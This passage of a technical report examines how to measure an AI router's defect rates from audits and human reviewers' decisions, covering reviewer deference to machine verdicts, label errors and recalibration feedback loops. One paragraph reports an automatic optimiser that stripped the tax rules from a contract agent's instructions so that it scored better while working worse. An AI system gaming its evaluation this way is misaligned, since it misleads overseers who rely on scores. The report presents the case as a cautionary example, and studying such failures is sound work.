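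The platform labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area, enough to detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting them would not have been a good substitute for labeling.

Few organisations could afford that many human labels, but labels from an LLM bring their own errors. If the LLM catches a share r of the defects and wrongly flags a share f of the sound outputs, the true defect rate is:

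(share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Suppose an LLM labels all 8,500 releases, catches 90% of the defects and wrongly flags 1% of the sound outputs. It flags 108 real defects and 84 sound outputs, so the apparent total is 192 when the true total is 120. The formula recovers 120, but only if the team knows the false-flag rate, f, accurately. If f were really 1.5% and the team used 1%, the corrected total would be about 167. Dobi and colleagues therefore have people check a random part of each day's sample, and they devote most of that effort to items without violations, because estimating a small f requires many such items.

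High agreement with human reviewers does not ensure that an automated judge can accurately measure errors among unreviewed outputs. Lovejoy reports that a judge agreed with human reviewers 94% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (95%), and recommends using such a judge to estimate performance on unreviewed cases. But the 6% disagreement rate is more than four times the defect rate among releases in the running example, so the judge's mistakes could easily outnumber the defects it is supposed to count. The company also sends reviewers the cases most likely to contain errors. If the 94% comes from those cases, it may not apply to unreviewed ones.

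### Where to spend the next labels

Before its first audit, a team doesn't know the defect rate of each group, so it can't choose the best way to divide labels among the groups. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) recommends auditing in two waves and demonstrates the method on 35,618 job advertisements that a small language model had classified as remote or not.

The model's labels would have passed the usual check, because about 95% of the advertisements it labeled remote were remote according to their own text. But the model missed 55% of those that employers had marked as remote. It tended to catch jobs when a short advertisement mentioned remote work at the top, and to miss them when a long one mentioned it only once. The missed jobs also paid more, which distorted the study's estimate of how remote work relates to pay. A router could have the same weakness if its verifier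 misses errors in long answers, and those answers may well matter most.

Farahat's first wave is a blind pilot of 150 to 300 cases from every group, including those the model did not flag. The second wave uses the statistician Jerzy Neyman's rule, which allocates labels to each group in proportion to its size times the spread of its results. When the aim is to count defects, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's defect rate in the pilot.

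If the pilot finds no defects in a group, the spread is zero and the rule gives that group no more labels, however large it is. Farahat avoids this problem by using the upper limit from the rule of three instead of zero. The table shows the effect on the running example, with an invented pilot of 50 outputs from each group and 250 labels left to allocate.

| Group | Size | Defects in pilot of 50 | Next labels, using zero | Next labels, using the rule of three |
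|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-scoring passed | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 182 |
| Low-scoring passed | 2,000 | 2 | 186 | 50 |
| Warned | 500 | 4 | 64 | 17 |

(The last column adds up to 249 because of rounding.)

If the team estimated the defect rate as zero, it would never again check these 6,000 outputs, even though up to 6% of them (360) could be defective. If it uses the upper limit from the rule of three instead, it uses most of its labels on these outputs. If it again finds no defects, the upper limit falls to about 1.3%, or 78 defects.

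Farahat's largest group was similar, with 28,500 advertisements that the model hadn't flagged and that contained no keyword for remote work. After the pilot, up to 3.3% of them could have been for remote jobs. Reading more of them, for a total of 336, turned up no remote jobs and lowered the upper limit to 0.9%, or about 250 advertisements.

In simulated audits of the same data, Neyman's rule reduced the variance of the main estimate, a pay gap, by 21% to 42% compared with a fixed division of labels. With a more accurate set of model labels, the reduction was only 6% to 19%. These percentages wouldn't apply exactly to a count of defects, but the reduction would probably still be larger when the model labels are less accurate, since a weak router leaves more of its errors in places where a fixed division assigns too few labels.

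## What does a reviewer's final decision tell us about the output?

An audit supplies labels for outputs that nobody reviewed. Reviewers have already approved, rejected or edited each escalated output, so their decisions can serve as labels for scoring the router without extra labeling work. But these labels record what the reviewer did with an output, which can differ from whether the output was defective.

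Suppose the router sends the operating-margin answer, with its figure from the 2024 column, to a reviewer. The answer can still enter the log as approved in any of these ways:

| What went wrong | Example | What would help to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer missed the defect | The reviewer opens the report but reads the wrong column too | Planted defects, or a second review |
| The reviewer followed the machine | The screen shows "figure found in annual report", and the reviewer approves without looking | A judgement recorded before the verdict appears |
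| The reviewer decided on other grounds | The reviewer sees the error but approves the draft because the client needs it by noon | A separate question about whether the output is defective |
| The approval belongs to another text | The reviewer corrects the figure, and the log attaches the approval to the original answer | A label tied to the exact version |

A rejection also doesn't prove that the output was wrong. A reviewer may reject a correct profit margin because company policy forbids releasing unaudited figures.

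### How reviewers' errors change the router's score

In the running example, the router escalates 1,000 outputs, 250 of them defective. The next table scores the same router against the decisions of four review teams, counting each rejection as a defect. The last column assumes a blind audit has correctly found the 250 defects on the other routes.

| Review team | Defects rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Measured precision | Measured recall |
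|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Makes no mistakes | 250 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| Catches 80% of defects, wrongly rejects 30 outputs | 200 | 30 | 23% | 48% |
| Catches 13.6% of defects, rejects nothing else | 34 | 0 | 3.4% | 12% |
| Catches 80%, but corrects and approves 150 of those defects | 50 | 30 | 8% | 24% |

The 23% is close to the true precision partly because two kinds of error offset each other. The team approved 50 defective outputs and rejected 30 sound ones, so 80 of its 1,000 labels are wrong. The labels are therefore less reliable for studying individual outputs than the small error in the precision suggests.

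The 13.6% is the catch rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. With reviewers like these, even a sound router would produce 966 approvals in 1,000 cases, and a manager would probably conclude that it is over-cautious. The manager would be right that the reviews are poor value if a released defect costs as much as ten reviews, because each review would then prevent harm worth only about a third of its own cost. But escalating less would not fix the real fault, which is that the reviewers miss most defects. Better reviewers could stop up to 216 more defects from the same queue.

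The team in the last row is as careful as the team with 23% measured precision. Its measured precision falls to 8% only because the log records corrected outputs as approved.

### Do reviewers follow the machine?

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much a model's suggestions can change the labels later used to score it. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 410 online workers to label quotes from community conversations, choosing themes from a fixed list. Their main test used 200 quotes about health and vaccination in New York. Five workers labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw only the quote, while others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

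When workers labeled without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When they saw GPT-4's proposals, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. For the same output, GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had read its suggestions. Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, also with no change in its output.

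Some of that rise may be real improvement. The task is subjective, unaided workers often disagreed with each other, and a suggestion can point out a theme that a worker overlooked. The experiment has no independent correct labels to separate improvement from imitation, so 0.47 isn't necessarily the right score either. But an organisation that had only the assisted labels would have reported 0.79 with no sign of a problem.

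The usual signs of careless work would not have revealed the suggestions' influence. Workers with suggestions took at least as long per quote, although they had one extra question to answer. They reported more confidence and failed about as many comprehension checks as workers without suggestions. The suggestions also changed which themes workers found in the quotes. The theme "basing decisions on data" applied to four quotes according to unaided workers and to 19 according to workers who saw GPT-4's list. A team that counts types of defect from its review log could similarly misjudge which types are common.

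Tasks with a right answer allow a more direct test. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check statements such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

| Error in the statement | Share of participants who caught it |
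|---|---:|
| Typing error in the figure | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks the definitions given in the instructions | 31% |

A margin taken from the 2024 column closely resembles the errors in the middle row, so roughly one reviewer in four might approve it. Participants also rejected correct statements. Just 21% accepted a figure whose correctness depended on a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions.

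Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a statement wrong. This group marked fewer statements wrong, so they missed more errors but also made fewer needless rejections. Their accuracy barely changed, but their labels shifted towards approval. Many review screens similarly ask for a reason or a replacement only when someone rejects an output. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so the labels depend partly on who is reviewing.

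Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their results don't show how many participants trusted the supposed AI and how many would have made the same mistake alone. A log of final decisions doesn't show this about reviewers either.

Reviewers don't always accept a model's verdict. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) is a set of messages in which several harmless details together reveal something private, such as an illness. A panel of language models checked each message against a list of quality criteria. Four of the benchmark's authors then rechecked 400 messages the panel had accepted, with two people on each. They judged every message before seeing the panel's verdicts and could then revise their answers. Their final judgements differed from the panel's majority on 809 of 15,314 points, and on 802 of those the reviewer failed something the panel had passed. *QuasiLeak-Bench*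 concludes that the reviewers did not defer to the panel.

That conclusion is plausible, but the ratio of 802 to 7 is weaker evidence than it looks. Every message in the sample had already passed, so most of the panel's votes were passes and reviewers had few chances to disagree with a fail. The reviewers were also researchers checking their own benchmark, so they had more reason to look for faults than a worker with a review queue. The published figures use only the final judgements, so they don't show how often the panel's reasons changed a reviewer's mind.

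The same four people behaved differently on another task, in which they searched 200 messages for the revealing details, first alone and then with a list proposed by Claude Opus 5. On a scale from 0 to 100, they scored 23.0 alone and 53.7 with the list, while the list by itself scored 60.1. They mostly kept what the model had proposed and seldom found what it had missed, which suggests that reviewers who can reject a bad verdict may still fail to notice when one is missing.

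### Decisions made on other grounds

A reviewer's decision depends on the standard the reviewer applies as well as on the output. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this in *One note in three*, using language models as the reviewers. They studied AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. One model proposed thousands of possible errors in the notes, and a panel of models decided which to uphold. The researchers then had 1,295 of these possible errors reviewed again, changing only the instruction. The reviewer upheld 9.3% of them under a strict instruction to dismiss an error whenever that was defensible, and 79.0% under a lenient one.

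A physician who didn't know the panel's decisions examined nine candidates that the panel had dismissed despite rating them important. The physician judged all nine to be genuine failures, and an independent clinician said the same of four others. The panel's reasons for dismissal included note-taking conventions and lack of importance. A dismissal therefore meant that a candidate fell below the panel's bar, and a team that counted dismissed candidates as sound text would have included real failures. The samples are small and were deliberately drawn from candidates rated important, so they don't give an error rate for dismissals in general.

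Reviewers apply different standards even when they share written criteria. In the recheck of 400 messages, one reviewer passed 109 of 200 on all the essential criteria and another passed 192 of 200. When two reviewers disagreed about a message, the stricter of the pair was the one who failed it in 107 of 120 cases. If an organisation moved a strict reviewer to the night shift, the router's measured precision could rise at night with no change in the outputs.

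*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a general framework that separates what a decision-maker cares about, such as a patient's medical need, from the label in the dataset, such as the cost of the patient's care. It also points out that people often use information the dataset lacks. A reviewer may have spoken to the client that morning, and nobody can reconstruct that conversation from the log.

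The simplest precaution is to ask the reviewer separately whether the output is defective by the written standard and what to do with it. A reviewer with a deadline can then answer "defective, release anyway", so the defect is still recorded for scoring the router.

### Edited outputs and lost labels

When a reviewer edits an output and approves the result, the approval applies only to the edited version. In the table of review teams, attributing the approvals to the original outputs made 150 defective ones look sound.

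Counting every edit as proof of a defect is also wrong, because some reviewers rewrite acceptable sentences. If reviewers reworded 100 of the 750 sound outputs, that rule would add 100 false defects and raise measured precision by ten percentage points. The record needs to show whether each edit corrected a defect or only improved the style.

*QuasiLeak-Bench* deals sensibly with labels that no longer match an edited message. Its reviewers repaired 1,178 messages, making a median of ten edits per message. When a message changed after someone had labelled it, the researchers kept the old label on file but used only labels that matched the repaired text.

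Software can also turn a reviewer's correct decision into a wrong label. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-checking system whose labels came from working contract reviewers. The program that loaded their decisions labelled a clause compliant whenever the record lacked a particular string, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement was labelled compliant although it lacked tax clauses that the law required. The AI agent correctly flagged the omission, and the evaluation counted this as an error.

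An automatic optimiser was rewriting the agent's instructions to improve its score. It removed the tax rules, so the agent scored better but did worse work. This is one practitioner's account of one system, but the same fault could occur elsewhere, since any default value for a missing label can cause it. In this case, the reviewer's written comment contradicted the label, so an organisation should keep comments, along with the exact text the reviewer judged and a record of what the screen showed at the time.

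### Recording a judgement before the verdict appears

A reviewer's final decision alone can't show why a wrong output was approved. Suppose an output misstates a company's operating margin, and the reviewer approves it after reading the verifier's note. The reviewer may have marked the figure wrong at first and then followed the verifier, or may have missed the error from the start. Recording the reviewer's judgement both before and after reading the note separates the two cases.

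*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) used this design with 51 high-school students who looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student did the task once with AI help and once without, 28 days apart, and the order varied between students. The researchers chose the images so that the AI agreed with the X-rays' public labels on only 35 of the 50. In the AI session, students gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer.

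Their first answers in the AI session matched the public labels 60.4% of the time, the same rate as in the session without AI, so committing to an answer first did not measurably reduce accuracy. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, they changed 243 of 2,550 answers, 184 towards the public label and 59 away from it. Their final accuracy was 65.3%, an apparent gain of about five percentage points.

A radiologist and two trainees then graded the same images without seeing the public labels, the AI's predictions or each other's grades, and met to settle their disagreements. They classed 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate. Measured against the panel's grades, accuracy on the other 27 was 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it. That gain was not statistically significant in the main test, although two other tests did detect a small gain.

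Most of the original benefit came from the 23 images that the panel couldn't classify. On these, students changed 116 answers towards the public label and 26 away from it. The benefit shrank more from dropping these images than from relabelling the others, because even with the public labels, the result on the remaining 27 was weak. When Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images and counted those 23 as all healthy or all arthritic, neither approach showed a clear benefit.

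The panel may be wrong, since its members' independent grades agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full five-grade scale. They also graded more severely on average than the people who made the public labels. So the study doesn't establish that AI help was useless to the students, but it does give good reason to distrust any estimate of that benefit based on a single set of answers, particularly if many of the cases are borderline.

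Hiding the machine's verdict also takes care. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) checked whether products and films recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. An LLM judge made most of the checks, and a person labelled 201 items to test the judge. The labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which might have biased the labels towards it. Ravikumar had 59 items relabelled with the verdict hidden, and 56 labels stayed the same.

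This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the second form also listed partly different catalogue entries, and all three changed labels involved entries that differed. With so few items, the test had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Ravikumar therefore claims only that the two sets of labels agree closely. A cleaner test would show the verdict for a random half of the items and change nothing else.

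Even when the score is hidden, reviewers of an escalation queue know that the router flagged every output they see. Mixing in some released outputs, as in a blind audit, removes that hint.

### Second reviewers and adjudication

A second reviewer can check some of the same outputs without knowing what the first team decided, ideally starting with the approvals. Suppose this reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen approvals, catches 80% of defects, and wrongly rejects 4% of sound outputs. If the first team also caught 80% of defects, the second reviewer would reject about nine of the 100. If the first team caught only 13.6%, the second reviewer would reject about 21. At six minutes per output, the check would take ten hours, and it would usually be enough to tell a careful team from a careless one.

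A second review works less well when both reviewers find the same defects hard to spot. Participants in the study by Beck and colleagues missed 69% of errors that broke the definitions. Two such people would both miss about 48% of them if their errors were independent, and probably more because some errors are harder to spot than others. Agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the output was sound.

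Agreement between two reviewers is weaker evidence about the output if both saw the same machine verdict. In the theme-labelling experiment, all five unaided workers agreed on 8% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When the screen highlighted those labels in advance, all five agreed on 38%. Agreement between reviewers is a common measure of label quality, and the shared suggestions raised it nearly fivefold.

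In adjudication, a third person or a meeting settles the cases on which reviewers disagree. This is a reasonable use of an expert's time, but it doesn't correct errors that the reviewers share, because only disagreements are referred. The outcome can also depend on the discussion. In the X-ray study, images with identical sets of independent grades sometimes got different final grades. A written rule for common disagreements would prevent some of these inconsistencies.

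Adjudicators also need a way to record that a case has no clear answer. The knee X-ray panel had one and used it for 23 images, nearly half the set. Without it, those images would have received definite labels that later readers had no reason to question. Evaluators can calculate results three times, counting such cases as sound, counting them as defective, and leaving them out. A conclusion that holds all three times is much safer.

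Human reviewers can still be wrong under any of these procedures. The researchers who scored 23.0 searched the messages without any machine output that could mislead them, yet they missed most of the revealing details. (Language models had helped to construct and verify the answer key, which may have favoured the model the researchers were compared with.) Blind review removes one source of error, but the remaining errors still need to be measured.

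### Waiting for later outcomes

Later events sometimes show whether the reviewer's decision was right. If the client reports a month on that the operating margin was wrong, the approval was a mistake, whatever the reviewer was thinking.

Outcomes are much less useful when the reviewer rejected or corrected the answer, because nobody will learn what the client would have done with the original. Guerdan and colleagues describe this as a general problem with decisions that affect the outcomes used to judge them. For example, a hospital might enrol a patient in a treatment programme because the patient looks likely to need expensive care. The programme can then raise the cost of care while improving the patient's health, so the later cost is a poor guide to whether the hospital chose well.

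The absence of a complaint is also weak evidence that an output has no defect. A team can treat a confirmed correction as proof of a defect and record it against the exact version that went out. It can leave outputs with no reported problem unlabelled until somebody checks them.

### Correcting for known error rates

If an organisation knows how often its reviewers make mistakes, it can correct their decisions with the same formula as an LLM's audit labels:

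true share of defects = (share rejected − f) / (c − f)

Here c is the share of defects that reviewers reject, and f is the share of sound outputs they reject. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent correction for human reviewers, stated in terms of correct answers.

The team that catches 80% of defects wrongly rejects 30 of 750 sound outputs, so f is 4%. It rejects 23% of the queue, and (0.23 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) gives 25%, the true precision. The team that catches 13.6% of defects rejects 3.4% of the queue, and 0.034 / 0.136 also gives 25%. In principle, even reviewers who miss most defects can provide an accurate estimate of precision.

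In practice the careless team's estimate would be far less certain, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. Suppose each team measures its catch rate with 100 planted defects and knows f exactly. For the careful team, the 95% interval for the catch rate puts the corrected precision between about 23% and 28%. For the careless team, which would catch about 14 of the 100, it puts it between about 15% and 40%. As Choi and colleagues show, reviewing more ordinary outputs doesn't reduce this part of the uncertainty, so the teams would need more cases with known answers.

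The known cases also have to resemble the real ones. Suppose a team plants typing errors, which reviewers catch 82% of the time, but the 250 real defects all break a definition, an error reviewers catch 31% of the time. Reviewers would reject about 78 of the 250. If the team divided by 82% instead of 31%, it would get a corrected precision of 9.5%, still far below the true 25%, and would trust it more than the raw figure.

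The formula also can't correct for a log that records edited outputs as approvals. Applied to the 8% in the earlier table, with the careful team's error rates, it gives about 5%, which is worse than no correction. Reviewers would have caught the planted defects by editing them, so the measured catch rate would include edits while the logged rejections would not.

Ravikumar shows how the correction can fail even when nothing is wrong with the labels. On a film catalogue, the LLM judge flagged between 0.6% and 2.7% of the titles recommended by each of four models as nonexistent. Correcting for the judge's error rates put three of the four figures below zero.

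The published results imply that the judge wrongly marked one of 40 existing films as missing, a false-flag rate of 2.5%. For the model with an apparent rate of 0.6%, the formula gives (0.006 − 0.025) / (1 − 0.025), or −1.9%, which is impossible. The person who checked the judge had also labelled only three films that really were missing, far too few to estimate the judge's catch rate on this catalogue reliably. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main results. On a catalogue of toys, where about half the recommended titles did not exist, the correction widened the range only from 49–61% to 44–65%.

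A negative estimate usually means that defects are rarer than the reviewer's own false alarms. Replacing it with zero would suggest there are no defects, which the data can't support. It is better to report a range that starts at zero and to label more cases. An organisation is likely to meet this problem sooner with released outputs, only 1.4% of which are defective in the running example, than with the escalation queue.

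The correction also estimates only a total, such as 50 defective outputs among the team's 770 approvals. It can't identify which 50 were defective, so it doesn't provide better labels for individual outputs.

When an organisation uses reviewers' labels to measure a machine's error rates, Choi and colleagues also require the reviewer's mistakes to be independent of the machine's, given the true answer. Reviewers who see the machine's verdict are likely to violate this assumption. If they approved everything the machine had passed, it would appear never to miss a defect, and a correction based on the reviewers' average catch rate would not reveal the problem.

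One decision per output is not enough to estimate the true share of defects when the reviewers' reliability is unknown. A rejection rate of 3.4% could come from careful reviewers checking a queue with almost no defects, or from careless reviewers missing most of the defects in a queue where a quarter of the outputs are defective.

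## How do decision-based labels distort calibration?

Many teams also use reviewers' decisions to recalibrate the router's confidence scores, since the log supplies new decisions every day. The scores usually need recalibration. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on questions that combined text and images, and all eight were overconfident on average. Even Claude Sonnet 5 was overconfident by 10.1 points, and the largest gap was 59.6 points. But recalibration fits the scores to whatever labels the team supplies, including mistaken approvals.

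### How to calibrate a score

Calibration starts with a set of outputs that have both a score and a label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) describes the common methods, which differ mainly in the shape of the correction they apply to the scores.

Histogram binning sorts outputs into score bands and replaces each score with the share of outputs in its band that are sound. Isotonic regression does the same, but it chooses the band edges from the data and never gives a higher raw score a lower corrected one. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve, σ(az + b), where z is the model's raw output and σ converts any number into a probability. It estimates only two numbers, a and b, so it needs fewer labels than binning, but it can be wrong if the true relationship has a different shape.

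A reliability diagram shows whether the correction worked. It plots the share of sound outputs in each band against the band's average score. If the score is calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the points' average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of outputs in each band. Here is an invented example with 1,000 outputs.

| Band | Outputs | Average score | Share sound | Gap |
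|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 600 | 0.95 | 93% | 2 points |
| Middle | 300 | 0.85 | 75% | 10 points |
| Low | 100 | 0.60 | 50% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 10, or 5.2 points.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each output's score and its outcome, which is 1 for a sound output and 0 for a defective one. At a score of 0.85, the squared difference is 0.0225 for a sound output and 0.7225 for a defective one. The Brier score also rewards separating good outputs from bad ones, so better separation can lower it even when calibration gets worse, as the scikit-learn software library's documentation page *Probability calibration* points out.

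### When approval stands in for correctness

Now suppose the labels are approvals, and reviewers approve every sound output but miss 60% of defects. In the middle band, they approve the 75% of outputs that are sound and 60% of the 25% that are defective, so the approval rate is 90%. If they miss 86.4% of defects, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the approval rate is 96.6%.

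With the 60% miss rate, recalibration changes the three scores to 0.97, 0.90 and 0.80. ECE falls from 4.8 points to zero when measured against approvals, but rises from 5.2 points to 10.0 when measured against the truth. The Brier score also makes the wrong score look better when measured against approvals. In the middle band, it is 0.09 for a score of 0.90 and 0.11 for the correct score of 0.75.

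If a released defect costs as much as ten reviews, the cost rule sets the threshold at 0.90. The router used to send the middle band to reviewers at 0.85, but now releases it. Each of those outputs has an expected error cost equal to 2.5 reviews, while reviewing it would cost only 1.

That comparison assumes that a review would catch the defect. These careless reviewers catch only 40% of defects, so reviewing a middle-band output prevents harm worth 1.0 on average, which equals the cost of the review. Releasing the band is therefore no worse than sending it to them. But the organisation would wrongly believe, and tell recipients, that 90% of these outputs are right when only 75% are, and it would not notice that careful reviewers could save up to 1.5 per output.

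If a pipeline releases bands with an approval rate of at least 0.90, the defect rate in those bands can be as high as 10% divided by the share of defects that reviewers catch.

| Share of defects reviewers catch | Highest defect rate released |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 13.6% | 73.5% |

Release is the wrong choice if reviewers correct many defective outputs that the log then records as approved. The earlier team catches 80% of defective outputs, and the log records three quarters of those caught as approved. The middle band then has an approval rate of 95%, so the router releases it at a cost of 2.5 per output. Review would have cost 1.5, including the cost of missed defects.

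Extra labels don't remove the bias. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) give the approval rate at any score as a + (b − a) × m. Here m is the true share of sound outputs, b is the share of sound outputs that reviewers approve, and a is the share of defects they approve. A larger sample only makes the estimate of this approval rate more precise. A majority vote may not help either. If three reviewers each miss 60% of defects independently, their majority vote misses 65%.

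Hanada and Futami measured the effect on public data about incomes, loans, mortgages and medical care, using simulated labellers with fixed error rates. Recalibrating to the faulty labels made true calibration worse in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and method. The table gives the true ECE, in points, for the binning method.

| Dataset | Original scores | Recalibrated to faulty labels | Recalibrated to corrected labels |
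|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incomes | 6.6 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Credit defaults | 8.4 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Mortgages | 6.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Medical care | 10.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

Another experiment used photographs that real people had labelled as animals or vehicles. Recalibrating to those people's labels cut the ECE measured against them from 2.8 points to 0.45, but raised the ECE measured against the reference labels.

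The corrected labels in the last column come from applying the formula that recovers a true defect rate from a rejection rate at each score. For the middle band, it gives (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75. The formula requires a and b, which Hanada and Futami show can be determined from the pattern of agreement among three reviewers, without knowing the correct answers, if the reviewers' errors are independent. Their errors are unlikely to be independent if they have all read the same machine verdict.

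The method also assumes that reviewers are equally careful at every score. If they are less careful when the score is high, they might miss 60% of defects overall but 80% in the middle band. The approval rate in that band would then be 95%, and the correction would give 0.875 instead of the true 0.75. Hiding the score from reviewers is a simple way to make the assumption more plausible.

Random labelling errors have the opposite effect to missed defects. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that they mix the true probabilities with even odds, which pulls confident scores towards 50%. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), models trained on clean labels were 6.6 points overconfident, with an ECE of 7.0 points. When 10% of the labels were flipped at random, they were 4.6 points underconfident, but ECE fell only to 6.4 points.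 ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a team should also report average confidence minus accuracy.

Another remedy is to give less weight to labels that contradict the model. *LWCal* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) did this on nine tasks and cut average ECE from 18.8 points to 11.3. A calibrator with clean labels reached 5.7. This method is risky for a router. If the verifier gives a score of 0.91 to the wrong operating margin and a careful reviewer rejects it, the method discounts the rejection as a probable mistake, even though it is the most useful label in the log.

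### Calibrating on escalated cases

So far the reviewers have seen outputs from all three bands. But a router with a threshold of 0.90 sends them only the middle and low bands, so the 600 outputs in the high band have no labels. Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled outputs come from the same distribution as the ones that will use the corrected scores, but here the two groups don't overlap.

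Even with perfect reviewers, none of the three methods can make up for the missing labels in the high band. Binning has no labeled outputs to count there, and isotonic regression can only extend its last step. Platt scaling extends the curve fitted to the middle and low bands, which predicts that 89% of outputs scored 0.95 are sound. The true share is 93%, so the correction would push the whole high band below the threshold and add 600 needless reviews. If the high band had many confident wrong-column errors and only 80% of its outputs were sound, the prediction would still be 89%.

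Selection can also distort calibration within a score band if the router uses more than the score. Suppose a source check sends some middle-band outputs to review and releases the rest. The released outputs probably have fewer defects than the reviewed ones at the same score, so a single corrected score can't be right for both groups. For this reason, *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) defines calibration separately for the cases a system accepts. Among accepted cases with a score of 0.7, 70% should have the predicted outcome. This is the calibration that matters to recipients of a router's released outputs, but the review log has no data on those outputs.

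### How the errors build up over several rounds

Teams usually recalibrate more than once, and each round determines the labels available for the next. The table continues the example of the team that misses 60% of defects, with the added assumption that reviewers can see the score and follow it to some extent. When the low band's score rises from 0.60 to 0.80, reviewers miss 80% of the defects in that band instead of 60%.

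| Round | Middle score | Low score | Released | New labels | Defects released |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 600 | 400 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 900 | 100 | 117 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 0 | 167 |

By the third round nobody reviews anything, so no new labels can reverse the decision. If reviewers ignored the score, the process would stop at round two, with the low band still under review. The 300 middle-band outputs would stay released in either case, even if a new report layout later doubled their defect rate.

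Only bands sent to review get new labels, so a score that is too low gets corrected, while an overestimate that leads to release does not. Chance can therefore move bands into release even if reviewers never make a mistake. Suppose 88% of a band is sound, just short of the threshold, and the team recalibrates each round on 50 new labels. At least 45 of the 50 will be sound about 44% of the time, which is enough to release the band. Over three rounds, the chance of release is 82%. The expected loss from releasing this band is at first only slightly higher than from reviewing it, at 1.2 per output against 1, but the team will have no warning if the band gets worse.

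*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyses a similar loop in lending, where a bank sees repayment outcomes only for applicants it accepts. Applicants may also change their behaviour in response to the model. When every applicant's outcome is known, repeated retraining settles on a stable model as long as that response is mild and the loss function meets certain regularity conditions. Retraining only on accepted applicants can produce a model as far from the right one as the allowed settings permit, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

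The proof uses an example in which every applicant would repay. The model accepts the 10% of applicants who have a certain feature, and they all repay. It then gives the feature more weight, which further lowers the scores of the other 90%. This worst case shows that the loop can go badly wrong, but not how often it does.

The theory assumes a fixed threshold, unlimited data and correct labels, whereas reviewers in a real pipeline make errors. Its labeled cases, like those in the bail example, fall on the opposite side of the threshold from the labeled cases in an escalation pipeline, but the argument works in either direction.

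As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues train the model for the worst plausible outcome among unlabelled cases, narrowing the range of outcomes by assuming that similar applicants repay at similar rates. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closest to a model trained on every label, while one that reused data from earlier rounds barely outperformed retraining on accepted applicants alone. Accepted cases can't show how similar the repayment rates are, so one of their experiments estimates this from a small group of applicants accepted at random, much like a random audit of released outputs.

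The router in *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) learns from each human decision, updates its calibration as the model changes, and randomly selects some outputs that score above the threshold for a human check. On four datasets, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human decisions than the alternatives. But it treats every human decision as correct, so it would learn from a careless team's approvals as readily as from a careful team's.

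### Recalibrating a crowd's judgements

Recalibration can correct biased human judgements if some of the answers are known. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Participants tried to spot cancerous white blood cells, which made up 20% of the unlabelled images. People tend to miss rare items more often than common ones.

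A third of the images each person saw had known answers, and people got feedback on those. Some groups gave yes-or-no answers and others gave probabilities. The table shows approximate results for the groups whose known-answer images also contained 20% cancerous cells.

| Labels | Cancerous cells missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Individual answers | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Individual probabilities, each person recalibrated | 60% | 3% |
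| Average of nine people, recalibrated again as a group | 9% | 3% |

Recalibrating each person separately made the misses worse, and averaging nine of the recalibrated judgements barely helped. The averages were far too low. About three quarters of the images with an average probability between 29% and 43% were cancerous. The second recalibration compared the averages with the known answers and raised the averages, which put most of these images above 50%. It used a two-parameter curve on the log-odds, close to Platt scaling.

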